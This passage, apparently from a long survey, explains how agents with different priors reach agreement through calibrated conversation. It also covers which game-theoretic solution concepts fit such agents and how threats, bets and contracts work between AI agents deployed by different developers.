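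The condition is *conversation calibration*. Among all the cases in which the agent answered v in a given round, just after its partner said v′, the event must have happened in a fraction v. This must hold for every round and every pair of numbers. (The full version groups the partner's numbers into ranges and allows small errors.) A perfect Bayesian's forecasts would be unbiased given the whole conversation, but conversation calibration considers only the last two numbers, which makes it practical for an algorithm to enforce.

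Suppose that in 100 cases the model said 0.7 and the doctor answered 0.4. If the doctor is conversation-calibrated, the event happened in 40 of them. The model's average squared error was 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.7² = 0.33, and the doctor's was 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. The improvement of 0.09 is the square of the gap between 0.7 and 0.4.

The rest of the argument follows Aaronson's. As long as the two parties disagree by more than ε in at least a fraction δ of cases, each round lowers the average error by at least about δε². In a long enough series of conversations, all but a fraction δ therefore end in agreement within about 1/(δε²) rounds. The final estimates are more accurate on average than either party's first ones, and the improvement is larger when the conversations are longer.

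Neither party needs the right prior for this to work. If Ann and Bob play the ticket game thousands of times with a fair draw, but Bob suspects that the draw favours ticket 1 and gives it a probability of 1/2, he will say 0.6 whenever he hears "not 4". Ticket 1 will win only about a third of those draws. A calibration procedure would learn from the record to replace his 0.6 with 1/3, the answer he would have given with Ann's prior. Collina and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that does this for any existing model, with any partner. The algorithm does not change the model's first prediction, but supplies calibrated predictions in later rounds.

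A Bayesian with a correct prior is automatically conversation-calibrated, up to random variation, so Aaronson's limit follows as a special case, apart from a constant factor. The method also extends to groups if one agent and each of the others are calibrated with each other, even if the others are not calibrated among themselves. For a group, the limit on the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of agents.

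*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) shows that two predictors' reports could both be calibrated against a single joint distribution exactly when the reports fit a common prior. When two agents are both calibrated against the same long record, the frequencies in that record serve as their common prior, even if the agents didn't start with it and don't know it.

### When agreement also pools information

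Calibrated agents can still agree before they have shared what they know. In the example with two fair coins, 1/2 is a perfectly calibrated forecast of whether the coins match, whatever each person saw, so both people can give that forecast and agree without learning whether the coins match.

Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, identify a condition that excludes such cases. If some rule using both agents' information predicts better than a constant forecast, then at least one agent must be able to do slightly better than a constant forecast using its own information alone. The coins violate this condition because neither coin alone helps predict a match. The condition holds for linear rules. For example, if a patient's risk is a weighted sum of a scan result that only the model sees and a pain score that only the doctor sees, then at least one of the two measurements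 helps predict the risk by itself.

The agents must also meet a stronger requirement than conversation calibration. Given the last two numbers, each agent's forecast must be at least as accurate as any rule in a chosen class that uses only that agent's information. If both conditions hold, the final forecasts are, over a long series, about as accurate as the best rule in the joint class, even though neither agent sees the other's data. For Bayesians, the forecast they agree on is at least as accurate as the best linear rule using their combined information, whatever their common prior.

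These protocols need agents that keep adjusting to each other. In *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, each agent instead trains once, fixes its model and passes its predictions along a network. This setup is closer to a chain of already trained language models, though its agents still learn from outcomes during training.

### Probabilities or actions

Agents often tell each other what they would do instead of how confident they are. Collina, Goel and colleagues show that suitably calibrated agents can agree on an action this way in fewer rounds (about 1/(εδ)). But they may agree on the wrong action, as Shi and colleagues show with a puzzle in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*.

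Three fair coin tosses, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each come out as +1 or −1. Alice sees the first and third, and Bob sees the second. They must answer yes or no, and the probability that yes is correct is

0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃.

If b₁ is +1, Alice starts by saying 0.70, because the terms that involve Bob's toss average out to zero for her. Bob infers b₁ from her number and adds or subtracts 0.15. Alice infers b₂ from his reply and adds or subtracts 0.10, which gives the full answer:

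| b₂, b₃ | Alice | Bob | Alice | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+1, +1** | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | Yes |
| **+1, −1** | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Yes |
| **−1, +1** | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 | No |
| **−1, −1** | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Yes |

Now suppose they can say only "yes" or "no". Alice says yes. Bob's probability is either 0.85 or 0.55, so he says yes too, and Alice learns nothing about his toss. She still thinks 0.70 and says yes again. They have agreed, but if b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1, the best answer is no. When b₁ is −1, the probabilities are mirrored around 0.5 and the same thing happens, so the pair choose the worse answer a quarter of the time. This reduces their accuracy only from 72.5%, when they exchange probabilities, to 70%, because these are the cases where the two answers are closest to equally likely.

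The advantage depends on honest and accurate numbers. Suppose Bob is underconfident and always reports a number halfway between his real probability and 0.5. When he means 0.85, he says 0.675. Alice expects either 0.85 or 0.55, so she reads 0.675 as 0.55, the nearer of the two, and infers the wrong result for his toss. A record of past rounds would fix this, because in those rounds yes is correct 85% of the time when Alice says 0.70 and Bob answers 0.675. Shi and colleagues prove that such a correction recovers the full answer for a range of distortions, including over- and underconfidence and a pull towards the previous speaker's number.

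### Language models in a maze

Shi and colleagues then tested pairs of agents on six-by-six mazes. Each agent saw the half of the cells that the other did not. They exchanged messages for several rounds before choosing each move. Small neural networks trained on this task did better when they exchanged probabilities than when they exchanged moves, and they improved over four rounds.

Off-the-shelf language models did not get the same benefit. On 30 mazes, with ten attempts at each, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano did about as well or worse when they exchanged stated probabilities instead of moves. GPT-4.1-mini improved slightly. The researchers then used 100 other mazes to fit a correction that used the previous message to make a model's stated probabilities better calibrated. After four rounds, the correction at least doubled each model's success rate compared with uncorrected probabilities.

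Some of that gain comes from the layout of the mazes, which run from top left to bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, replacing any forecast that favoured up or left with an even split between down and right worked about as well as the fitted correction. For GPT-5, the fitted correction was slightly better, which is weak evidence that the models used finer differences in probability.

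Sending more information didn't solve the problem. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano almost never succeeded when each agent received its partner's full response, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map. In the forecasting experiments, by contrast, copies of a model improved when they read each other's reasons but not when they saw only numbers. Those reasons sometimes contained the answer, whereas a long description of half a maze may be harder to use than four probabilities.

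### Questions that come up only once

Calibration needs many similar cases with known outcomes. Collina, Goel and colleagues' algorithm needs a number of cases proportional to 1/(ε⁶δ³) to guarantee agreement within 2/(δε²) rounds. With ε and δ at 0.1, that is on the order of a billion cases. The guarantee covers even the worst possible sequence of cases, and the maze correction helped after only 100 mazes. But a company whose agents discuss a few hundred mergers a year can't rely on the guarantee.

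Calibrated agents can also agree without knowing much. If 30% of patients relapse, two agents that forecast 0.3 for every patient are conversation-calibrated and agree immediately. The theorem guarantees an improvement from conversation only if the agents' first forecasts differ.

An election happens once, so two models that give a candidate a 0.62 and a 0.55 chance of winning have no record of that election to learn from. If their operator included the question in a series of a thousand forecasts on other subjects, calibration over the series would limit how often the models end up far apart. The election could still be one of the exceptions, and difficult or unusual questions seem the most likely to be. To get a guarantee for a single conversation, Collina, Goel and colleagues have to assume again that both parties are Bayesians with a common and correct prior. Nayebi also wants people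 and AI systems to resolve disagreements about values. Calibration helps even less with these, because there may be no outcome to check the answers against.

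## Solution concepts for players with different priors

Agents that never reach agreement may still have to compete or coordinate. To predict what they will do, game theorists use *solution concepts*, which are rules for selecting some of the possible strategies in a game. Nash equilibrium and correlated equilibrium are the best known. When players have different priors, a solution concept that assumes little about what they know tends to rule out few strategies, and stricter concepts may assume knowledge the players have no way to acquire.

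### A game that both players expect to win

In *matching pennies*, Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. If the sides match, Colin pays Rowena 1, and if they differ, Rowena pays Colin 1. Suppose each player has two possible types:

| Type | Plays | Is certain the opponent will play | Expects to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rowena, heads type** | Heads | Heads | 1 |
| **Rowena, tails type** | Tails | Tails | 1 |
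| **Colin, heads type** | Heads | Tails | 1 |
| **Colin, tails type** | Tails | Heads | 1 |

Each type plays the best reply to what it expects the other player to do, so all four types are rational. If the players know that these are the only possible types, their rationality is common knowledge. Both players still expect to win, even though one player's gain is the other's loss.

The game is in effect a bet that every type would accept, which a common prior rules out. Both players would have to win 1 on average under that prior, but their expected payoffs must add up to zero. The contradiction remains even if each type is only 90% sure of the opponent's choice, because each would then expect to win 0.8 and the averages would add up to 1.6.

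With a common prior and common knowledge of rationality, only one pattern of play is possible. Let the first letter of each pair be Rowena's move and the second Colin's, so HT means that Rowena plays heads and Colin plays tails. Rowena is willing to play heads only if HH is at least as likely as HT, and tails only if TT is at least as likely as TH. Colin is willing to play tails only if HT is at least as likely as TT, and heads only if TH is at least as likely as HH. Together, these conditions form a cycle, so all four pairs have probability 1/4 and both players expect to win nothing.

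Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, recall Aumann's observation that in a two-person zero-sum game, a correlated equilibrium can't give both players more than a Nash equilibrium does. When the players disagree about probabilities, both can expect more than their Nash payoffs, each according to their own probabilities.

### Rationalizability

A cautious starting point is to assume only that the players' payoffs and rationality are common knowledge. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, study what follows from this. An action is *rationalizable* if it is a best reply to some belief about what the other players will do, and that belief gives weight only to actions that are rationalizable too. To find these actions, one deletes every action that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do, then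 repeats the process with the actions that remain. (The alternative can be a random mixture of actions.)

In matching pennies, no strategy is deleted. Rowena may play heads because she expects Colin to play heads. He would play heads if he expected her to play tails, she would play tails if she expected him to play tails, and he would play tails if he expected her to play heads. These are the four types in the table.

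Rationalizability can still make sharp predictions in other games. Forges and Ray discuss this one, in which the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Bottom always gives the row player a lower payoff than top, and middle always gives the column player a lower payoff than left. With those two strategies eliminated, top always gives the row player a higher payoff than middle, and left always gives the column player a higher payoff than right. Rational players therefore choose top and left, whatever their priors.

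With three or more players, it matters whether a player is allowed to believe that the others' choices are correlated. Suppose Matt can bet on a game between Rowena and Colin, with payoffs from an example by Brandenburger and Dekel. A bet on heads pays 1 if Rowena plays heads, a bet on tails pays 1 if she plays tails, and a bet on a match pays 0.7 if she and Colin play the same side. If Matt thinks two heads and two tails are equally likely and nothing else is possible, the bet on a match is worth 0.7 and the others 0.5. If he thinks they choose independently, the bet on a match is never best, because a match can't be more likely than Rowena's more likely side and it pays less. Brandenburger and Dekel allow for both kinds of belief, and the version with correlation suits agents that may share a model.

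*Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* argues that the search for solution concepts often obscures the difference between advising a player and predicting what the player will do. If Rowena thinks Colin is 60% likely to play heads, she should play heads, but an observer has to know her belief to predict that choice. An experimenter can ask a language model for the probability it assigns to another player's move, though models' decisions don't always follow the probabilities they state.

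### Subjective correlated equilibrium

In a subjective correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974, players receive private signals about an outside event, such as a horse race, and each has their own prior for it. A player's plan gives an action for every signal, and it must maximise the player's expected payoff under their own prior, given the other players' plans. So the players have to be right about one another's plans, but they may disagree about how likely the signals are.

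The definition lets players plan foolish actions after signals they think impossible. In an example from Brandenburger and Dekel, a light is either green or red, and only Rowena sees it. She is certain it will be green, while Colin thinks the colours are equally likely. Rowena gets 3 from playing up if Colin plays left and 1 if he plays right, and she gets nothing from playing down. A plan to play up on green and down on red is still optimal under her prior, because she never expects to see red. Colin gets 0 from left and 2 from right if Rowena plays up, and 4 from left and 1 from right if she plays down. Given her plan, he expects 2 from left and 1½ from right, so he plays left, even though Rowena would have no reason to play down if she saw red.

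An *a posteriori equilibrium* rules this out by requiring players to take the best action after every signal, however unlikely they thought that signal was. Rowena then always plays up, and Colin plays right. Brandenburger and Dekel proved that a posteriori equilibrium allows exactly the same actions and expected payoffs as rationalizability.

Their proof uses a mediator who privately recommends a rationalizable action to each player. Every such action is a best reply to some belief, so we can assume that a player who hears the recommendation holds that belief about what the mediator told the others. In matching pennies, Rowena follows a recommendation of heads because it makes her certain that Colin was told heads, while Colin follows a recommendation of heads because it makes him certain that Rowena was told tails. Conversely, every action in an a posteriori equilibrium is rationalizable,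 because it is a best reply to actions that the other players also use in that equilibrium.

Common knowledge of rationality therefore leads to a kind of equilibrium, but one that adds no further predictions. In a two-player game, it leads to Nash equilibrium, even without a common prior, if each player's own signal does not change what that player expects the other to do. Rowena then has the same belief about Colin after either recommendation, so she will follow both only if she thinks he is equally likely to play heads or tails. Language models could easily violate this condition, since irrelevant remarks in a prompt can change their probabilities.

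Play of this kind is also poor evidence of different priors. Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos proved that any decisions explained by different priors can also be explained by errors in processing information, and vice versa. For example, Rowena and Colin could share a prior in which the mediator's four possible pairs of recommendations are equally likely. If Rowena then wrongly infers that Colin always hears what she hears, and Colin wrongly infers that Rowena always hears the opposite of what he hears, they will play exactly as the four types do.

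### Nash equilibrium with different priors

Harsanyi defined *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* both with and without a common prior. Each player has a plan that gives an action for each of that player's possible types. Everyone knows everyone's plan, and each type's action must be a best reply to the other players' plans, given that player's own prior about the types.

The four types in matching pennies satisfy this definition. Rowena's prior gives probability 1/2 to the two heads types meeting and 1/2 to the two tails types meeting. Colin's prior gives probability 1/2 to each of the two pairs that match a heads type with a tails type. The players agree about what every type would do and disagree only about which types will meet.

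Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *Learning to play Bayesian games*, argue that it is hard to justify assuming that players agree about each other's strategies but disagree about the probabilities of chance events. In a version of one of their examples, Colin sees how a penny landed and gets 1 for naming the right side. Rowena can bet that he will say heads, and Matt can bet that he will say tails. A winning bet pays 1, a losing bet pays nothing, and either of them can take a sure 3/4 instead. Rowena gives heads a probability of 0.9, and Matt gives tails a probability of 0.9. Both know that Colin will name the right side, so both bet. Under a common prior, at most one of them would bet, because heads and tails can't both have a probability of 3/4 or more.

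The example uses three players because two would not always be enough to separate different priors from a common one. If two players have independent types and payoffs that depend only on their own types and on the actions, any equilibrium with different priors is also an equilibrium under some common prior. Neither player's prior beliefs about their own type affect what they do, so the common prior can take the probabilities for Rowena's type from Colin and those for Colin's type from Rowena.

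Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine also point out an inconsistency. Rowena and Matt may disagree about how likely heads is if the analyst calls the source of the uncertainty chance, but not if the analyst calls it a player. Suppose a dealer who doesn't care about the result chooses which side of the penny to show, and chooses heads exactly as often as the toss produced it. Nothing has changed for Rowena and Matt, but the dealer is now a player. In a Nash equilibrium everyone knows every player's strategy, so Rowena and Matt can no longer disagree.

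Dekel and Gul have broader doubts about deriving equilibrium from what players know. Aumann and Brandenburger's result for two players requires the players' conjectures to be mutual knowledge. If the players are certain of, and agree on, what both conjectures are, they must be right, because each knows their own. So the condition means that each player correctly identifies what the other expects. It fails in matching pennies when two heads types meet. Rowena is right that Colin expects tails from her, but Colin thinks she expects tails from him when she actually expects heads.

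Dekel and Gul find it peculiar that, with more than two players, the result needs either a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures, or independence and mutual knowledge of the conjectures. The common prior is especially awkward because it describes a stage at which players may not know whether they are rational. For players who never went through such a stage, Dekel and Gul know of no conditions on their actual beliefs that would lead to Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

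These objections don't show that players won't reach an equilibrium, only that reasoning about each other's rationality isn't enough to get them there.

### When players are unsure of the payoffs

A version of rationalizability works for players who are uncertain about more than each other's actions. *Interim correlated rationalizability* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2007) applies the deletion procedure separately to each type. An action survives a round if it is a best reply to some forecast of the others' types, their actions and the state of the world. The forecast must agree with what that type already believes about the state and the others' types, and it can give positive probability only to actions that have survived so far. The players don't need a common prior, but they must be rational, and their rationality and their beliefs about the state must be common certainty, meaning that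 everyone is certain of them, everyone is certain that everyone is certain of them, and so on.

Matching pennies has no uncertainty about payoffs, so this again allows either side. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris give an example in which payoffs depend on a hidden state, which can be the toss of a penny. Rowena and Colin both think the penny is fair, and neither can see how it lands. Each decides whether to bet, and betting costs 1. If both bet, Colin pays Rowena 3 on heads, and she pays him 3 on tails.

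Betting survives every round for both players. Rowena may think Colin will bet if the penny landed heads and decline if it landed tails. She then expects ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = ½ from betting. Colin may think the reverse about her. Each believes they have predicted the other's choices correctly and the other has not, although they agree about the coin.

It seems strange for Rowena to think that Colin's choice depends on a penny he can't see. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris reply that if she doesn't know what determines his choice, she has no reason to treat it as independent of everything else she doesn't know. They add that a third party might know the state and influence him. This is unlikely for a real coin toss, but more plausible when two models bet on a public event and one suspects that the other's training data covers the result.

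The common prior matters if a player who bets alone loses 4 instead of 1. Betting is then no longer rationalizable for any type that fits a common prior. But if Rowena is certain of heads and Colin is certain of tails, and this is common knowledge, both can still bet, and each expects to gain 2.

The first round of deletion depends only on a type's beliefs about the state, the second also on its beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on. An experimenter who asks two models about ten levels of beliefs can carry out ten rounds. Any action deleted in those rounds stays deleted, though an eleventh round might delete more. By contrast, Lipman proved that no finite number of levels can normally refute a common prior. The concept's main drawback is that many actions can survive.

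### Learning from repeated play

Players who can't work out what to expect of each other may be able to learn it. Suppose Rowena and Colin play matching pennies every day, and all four pairs of types are equally likely each day. Rowena's heads type is certain that Colin will play heads, but he plays tails on half the days when she is that type.

In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player's strategy is the best one given their beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what the player observes but can be wrong about everything else. If Rowena and Colin see each other's choices, their beliefs about those choices must match what they see, so neither can keep expecting to win. In general, if players see the actions, and their payoffs depend only on the actions and their own types, the self-confirming strategies are exactly the Nash equilibrium strategies of the game in which every player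 has the correct prior.

The same thing happens to Rowena and Matt's bets. If the penny is fair, both will see Colin say heads half the time. Each bet is then worth 1/2, so both will take the sure 3/4. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine conclude that learning rarely justifies a Nash equilibrium with different priors. Players who get enough feedback to learn one another's plans normally also learn how common each type is. Without that feedback, we can't expect them to know the plans. If players observe nothing, any strategy that isn't clearly inferior can persist.

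Players can keep different priors indefinitely if their own choices prevent them from getting evidence. Suppose Rowena and Colin are partners, and a penny stays under a cup that nobody lifts. Every day, each names a side. If both are right they get 1 each, if both are wrong they lose 1 each, and if they name different sides they get nothing. Rowena is certain of heads and Colin of tails, so they always name different sides and get nothing. Both expected this, and they never find out that they would each have earned 1 a day if the one who was wrong had switched sides.

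Self-confirming equilibrium also allows players to be wrong about options they never try. Suppose a round of matching pennies costs each player 0.1 and takes place only if both agree. Rowena thinks Colin is equally likely to play either side, so she expects to lose the fee and always declines. If Colin would have played heads every time, she could have gained 0.9 a round.

In another example from Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, a player learns something as one type and fails to use it as another. The player can stay out and get nothing, or go in. A brave type who goes in gets 1 or 2, depending on the state, and a timid type gets 2 or −1. The states are equally likely, so the timid type would gain 1/2 on average by going in. The brave type always goes in and sees how often each state occurs. But the timid type stays out, believing that the bad state occurs whenever the player is timid. A language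 model could make a similar mistake if it played boldly under one set of instructions and cautiously under another.

Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine don't defend the common prior assumption and think some situations are better modelled without it. They also allow that players with different priors might reach equilibrium by deliberation instead of experience. But it isn't clear how deliberation would select one equilibrium when there are several, and finding even one can take a lot of information and computation.

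### Learning with a wrong model

A player can also fail to learn the truth despite good feedback. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, study players who consider only a limited set of possibilities, which may not include the truth. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player believes the possibility in their set that best fits what they observe, and plays the best strategy given that belief.

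The measure of fit is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For each outcome, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the probability the player assigned, then averages these logarithms using the true probabilities as weights. If an outcome always happens and a player gives it probability p, the divergence is −ln p, which is zero only when p is 1.

Suppose Rowena is certain that Colin plays heads between 60% and 90% of the time, and Colin is certain that Rowena plays tails between 60% and 90% of the time. Both therefore play heads every round, and Rowena always wins. Her best-fitting belief is that Colin plays heads 90% of the time, so she expects to win 0.8 a round. Colin sees only heads, so he settles on the belief that Rowena plays tails 60% of the time, which has a divergence of −ln 0.4 = 0.92, compared with 2.30 for 90%. He expects to win 0.2 a round but keeps losing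 1.

So both players can keep expecting to win a zero-sum game, however long they play and however clearly they see the results. Like the two agents who were each certain of a different bias for the same coin, Colin has ruled out the true long-run frequency, but he still considers every result of a single round possible.

Nash equilibrium and self-confirming equilibrium are the special cases of Berk-Nash equilibrium in which players have correct models. Esponda and Pouzo show how learning can lead to Berk-Nash equilibrium. Their later survey, *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), emphasises that players' actions affect the data they learn from. Which wrong belief best fits the data can therefore depend on how they act.

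Colin never asks whether his model is wrong, even after losing a thousand rounds, but a real player might. The concept also requires the analyst to know which possibilities each player considers, and nobody has such a list for a language model. An experimenter could look for signs of such a list by giving the language model a long record of an opponent who always plays heads and checking whether its forecast of heads approaches certainty or levels off below it.

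### Which concept suits which agents

When two models meet once and neither has seen the other play, each has little basis for predicting the other's plans correctly. Rationalizability is then easier to defend than any kind of Nash equilibrium. If the models are also unsure of the payoffs, the appropriate version is interim correlated rationalizability. In matching pennies, rationalizability rules out no action, so it gives the operator no prediction. The operator can measure what each model expects the other to do, or choose a different game.

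In the best case, the new game has a *dominant strategy*, an action that is best whatever the others do. Luo and colleagues designed such a game for language models that forecast the same question. Each model submits a forecast and a wager. Its payout is the wager multiplied by its score minus two things: a baseline that depends only on the other models, and a charge proportional to the wager. A model can't affect the baseline, and the scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, so submitting its true forecast is best whatever it believes about the others, whether or not the models have a common prior.

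A model's best wager, however, depends on how well it expects the others to do. If it expects to beat the baseline by 0.14 and the charge is equal to the wager, its best wager is half that advantage, or 0.07. A wager that is best under one model's prior may therefore look mistaken under another's. In experiments, Luo and colleagues trained networks to set the wagers from the models' internal states, and the combined forecasts were about as accurate as those from centralised methods.

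Self-confirming or Berk–Nash equilibrium is the right solution concept for repeated play, but only if the agent can learn from earlier rounds. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed between conversations, so it can learn about an opponent only from a history in its context. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* models language models as learning this way. If the operator starts each round with an empty context, the model plays each round with no knowledge of the earlier ones.

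A company may also run many copies of a model against many opponents. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine allow players in the same role to hold different beliefs and strategies when each role is filled by a large population and players are matched at random. Initially identical copies that see only their own matches could therefore come to expect different behavior from the same kind of opponent. Giving them all the same log of matches would remove that source of disagreement.

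The common prior assumption is most plausible when two copies of the same agent play each other. If their common prior and their rationality are also common knowledge, correlated equilibrium applies, and neither copy should expect to win at matching pennies. But correlated equilibrium, like the other concepts here, assumes that a player considering a different action can treat the opponent's action as fixed.

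Dekel and Gul defend that assumption in the *prisoner's dilemma*, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Some people argue that two players in identical positions will choose alike, so each should cooperate. Dekel and Gul answer that the players will choose alike because both will defect. A player who considers cooperating instead can't assume that the other will do the same.

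This argument is convincing for two people, but less convincing for two copies of a model that receive identical prompts and answer without random sampling. Their answers come from the same computation, so they can't differ. An experimenter can find out what both copies will do by running one of them, whichever side is right about what they ought to do.

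## Threats, bets and contracts between agents with different priors

An agent that misjudges another agent's beliefs can suffer large losses. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) considers several developers who each release an agent to act on their behalf. The agents will have private information, such as their goals or technical capabilities. Unless the developers coordinate, they can't expect their agents to form the same beliefs about that information, or even to know each other's beliefs. Clifton calls this the *prior selection problem*.

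### A threat that goes wrong

In Clifton's example, one agent (the threatener) demands resources from another (the target) and threatens to do serious damage if the target refuses. The threatener may have committed itself to carrying out the threat or may be bluffing, and the target can't tell which.

Suppose the target loses 20 if it gives in and 100 if the threat is carried out. The target gives in if it thinks the threatener is more than 20% likely to have committed to the threat, because at 20% the expected loss from refusing is 0.2 × 100 = 20. Carrying out the threat is also the worst outcome for the threatener, so it commits only if it expects the target to give in.

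Suppose the target thinks commitment is 10% likely, but the threatener believes the target puts it at 30%. The threatener reasons that the target will expect to lose 30 by refusing and will prefer to pay 20, so it commits and makes the threat. The target actually expects to lose only 10 by refusing. It refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and the target loses 100.

| Target's probability of commitment | Threatener's guess at that probability | Result |
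|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 30% | The target pays 20 |
| **10%** | 10% | No committed threat |
| **30%** | 10% | No committed threat, though one would have worked |
| **10%** | 30% | The threatener carries out the threat |

The threatener knows whether it has committed, so it only has to predict the target's prior on that question. If it knew that the target put the probability at 10%, it would not make the threat, however wrong it thought that estimate was. Two agents with different priors can therefore avoid this disaster if each knows the other's prior.

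The example also works only if bluffers make the same threats as committed agents. If only committed agents made threats, the target would infer commitment from the threat and pay.

Clifton concludes that agents who agree on the probability of commitment always avoid executed threats. This holds only if the target has no relevant private information. Suppose both agents put the probability of commitment at 30%. Nine targets in ten would lose 20 by giving in, the tenth would lose 50, and only the target knows its own loss. The tenth target refuses, because it expects to lose only 30 by refusing. If the threatener gains 20 from a successful threat and loses 50 by carrying one out, it gains an average of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13 per threat. It will therefore threaten every target and carry out one threat in ten, even with a common prior. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites earlier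 research that traces damaging and avoidable conflict to such uncertainty about others' capabilities and objectives.

### Is the problem really about priors?

In the comments on Clifton's post, one reader argued that the prior selection problem is just one case of not knowing your partner. The best action depends heavily on the partner, and an agent that is wrong about its partner can do arbitrarily badly. Clifton agreed, but answered that developers can coordinate in advance so that their agents know the important facts about each other. The reader replied that developers who could coordinate that well might as well build one agent instead of two. Another commenter thought a middle case was possible, where developers can settle a few things beforehand but not every situation their agents might meet.

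The threat example supports the reader's description, because the threatener needs to know the target's probability but does not need to hold the same one. Clifton's narrower description is still useful because it identifies something specific that developers could agree on.

### Agreeing on a prior in advance

Clifton suggests that, at one extreme, developers could agree to design their agents to always form the same probabilities from public information. A more modest agreement would cover only high-stakes encounters, such as those that could escalate into destructive conflict.

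Any such agreement affects who wins, because the target pays 20 if the agreed figure is 30% and nothing if it is 10%. Clifton notes that asking the agents for their probabilities and averaging the answers would therefore give them a reason to lie. If both think commitment is 30% likely, the target can report 0% and bring the average down to 15%, which is low enough to deter the threat. The threatener can then report 100% and raise the average to 50%, so the result no longer depends on what either agent believes.

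Clifton proposes instead that the agents agree on a rule that picks the probability that best fits data both have seen. Suppose threateners carried out 6 of the 40 refused threats in public records. The probability with the smallest squared error is 6/40, or 15%, so the threatener does not commit. The agents don't have to report their beliefs under this rule, so they can't lie about them.

When there are few records, the estimated chance that a threat will be carried out depends heavily on the rule used to calculate it, much as it would on a prior. Suppose threateners carried out 1 of 4 refused threats. A rule that uses the observed frequency gives 25%, and the target gives in. A rule that starts from Beta(1, 9) gives 2/14, or 14%, and the target refuses. Records of catastrophic threats are likely to be scarce, so developers would have to argue about the rule much as they would have argued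 about the prior. They would probably find it easiest to agree before they knew whether their agents were more likely to make threats or receive them.

A threatener could also manipulate the data by acting on three threats that are easy to carry out. That would raise the record from 6 in 40 (15%) to 9 in 43 (21%), and the next target would pay. Each developer would also need evidence that the other's agent acts on the agreed number, since models' decisions don't always follow the probabilities they output.

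A different remedy reduces the damage from an executed threat. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that a developer gives an agent so that others will threaten it instead of something the developer cares about. If the threatener misjudges the target's prior and carries out the threat, the developer loses little of value. For this to work, the agent must respond to threats against the surrogate goal exactly as it would to threats against the original. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tested four ways of getting language models to do this. Fine-tuning and a three-step prompting procedure worked about equally well. The agents don't need to agree on any probability, but the threatener must find the surrogate an equally attractive target.

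### Bets that both sides welcome

Different priors can also lead agents into deals that both of them want. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) credits a 1982 paper by Milgrom and Stokey with the rule that traders with a common prior normally shouldn't trade on new information alone, and gives an example of how disagreement changes that rule.

Alice and Bob each own 5 units of a good in each of three possible states, so they have no risk to share. Each one's utility is the square root of the amount they have. If they disagree about the probability of the middle state, Alice may agree to hold 4.81 units in the other two states and 5.30 in the middle one, with Bob taking the opposite side. Alice expects to gain if she gives the middle state a probability above about 39%, and Bob expects to gain if he gives it less than about 38%. A disagreement of little more than one percentage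 point can therefore be enough for both to expect to gain from the bet.

In every state, however, the agents' utilities add up to slightly less than before the trade. They have taken on risk only for the chance to profit from each other's mistakes. A shared manager who wanted both to do well would have reason to forbid the trade, although both agents would object.

Agreement between people with different priors isn't always suspect. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) uses the term *spurious unanimity* for cases where people favour the same option only because they differ in both tastes and beliefs. It contrasts these with cases where people with the same tastes reach the same conclusion from different priors. Suppose Ann and Bob both value a reform at 30 in a good state and −70 in a bad one, and the current policy at 0. Ann gives the good state a probability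 of 0.6 and Bob gives it 0.3. The reform's expected value is −10 for Ann and −40 for Bob, so both reject it, and they are right to do so whichever of them has the better probability.

Agents who are unsure of their own probabilities may have no reason to bet with each other. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) reviews results on agents who each consider a set of priors plausible and judge an option by its lowest expected value across that set. If their total wealth is the same in every state, giving each agent an amount that doesn't vary by state is efficient exactly when their sets share at least one prior.

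If one model considers any probability from 0.57 to 0.67 plausible for an election result and another considers any from 0.50 to 0.60 plausible, the ranges overlap and no bet would be acceptable to both. If the ranges are instead 0.60 to 0.64 and 0.53 to 0.57, both would accept a bet priced at 0.585. Many models' answers change with irrelevant details of the prompt, so a range may describe their beliefs better than a single number.

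### A contract that rewards the better predictor

Two parties can also build their disagreement into a contract. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked how a machine should act on behalf of two owners with different beliefs. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would raise one owner's expected utility without lowering the other's, where each owner's expected utility is calculated from their own beliefs. Harsanyi had shown that if the owners have a common prior, such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. With different priors, the weights have to change as the machine learns more.

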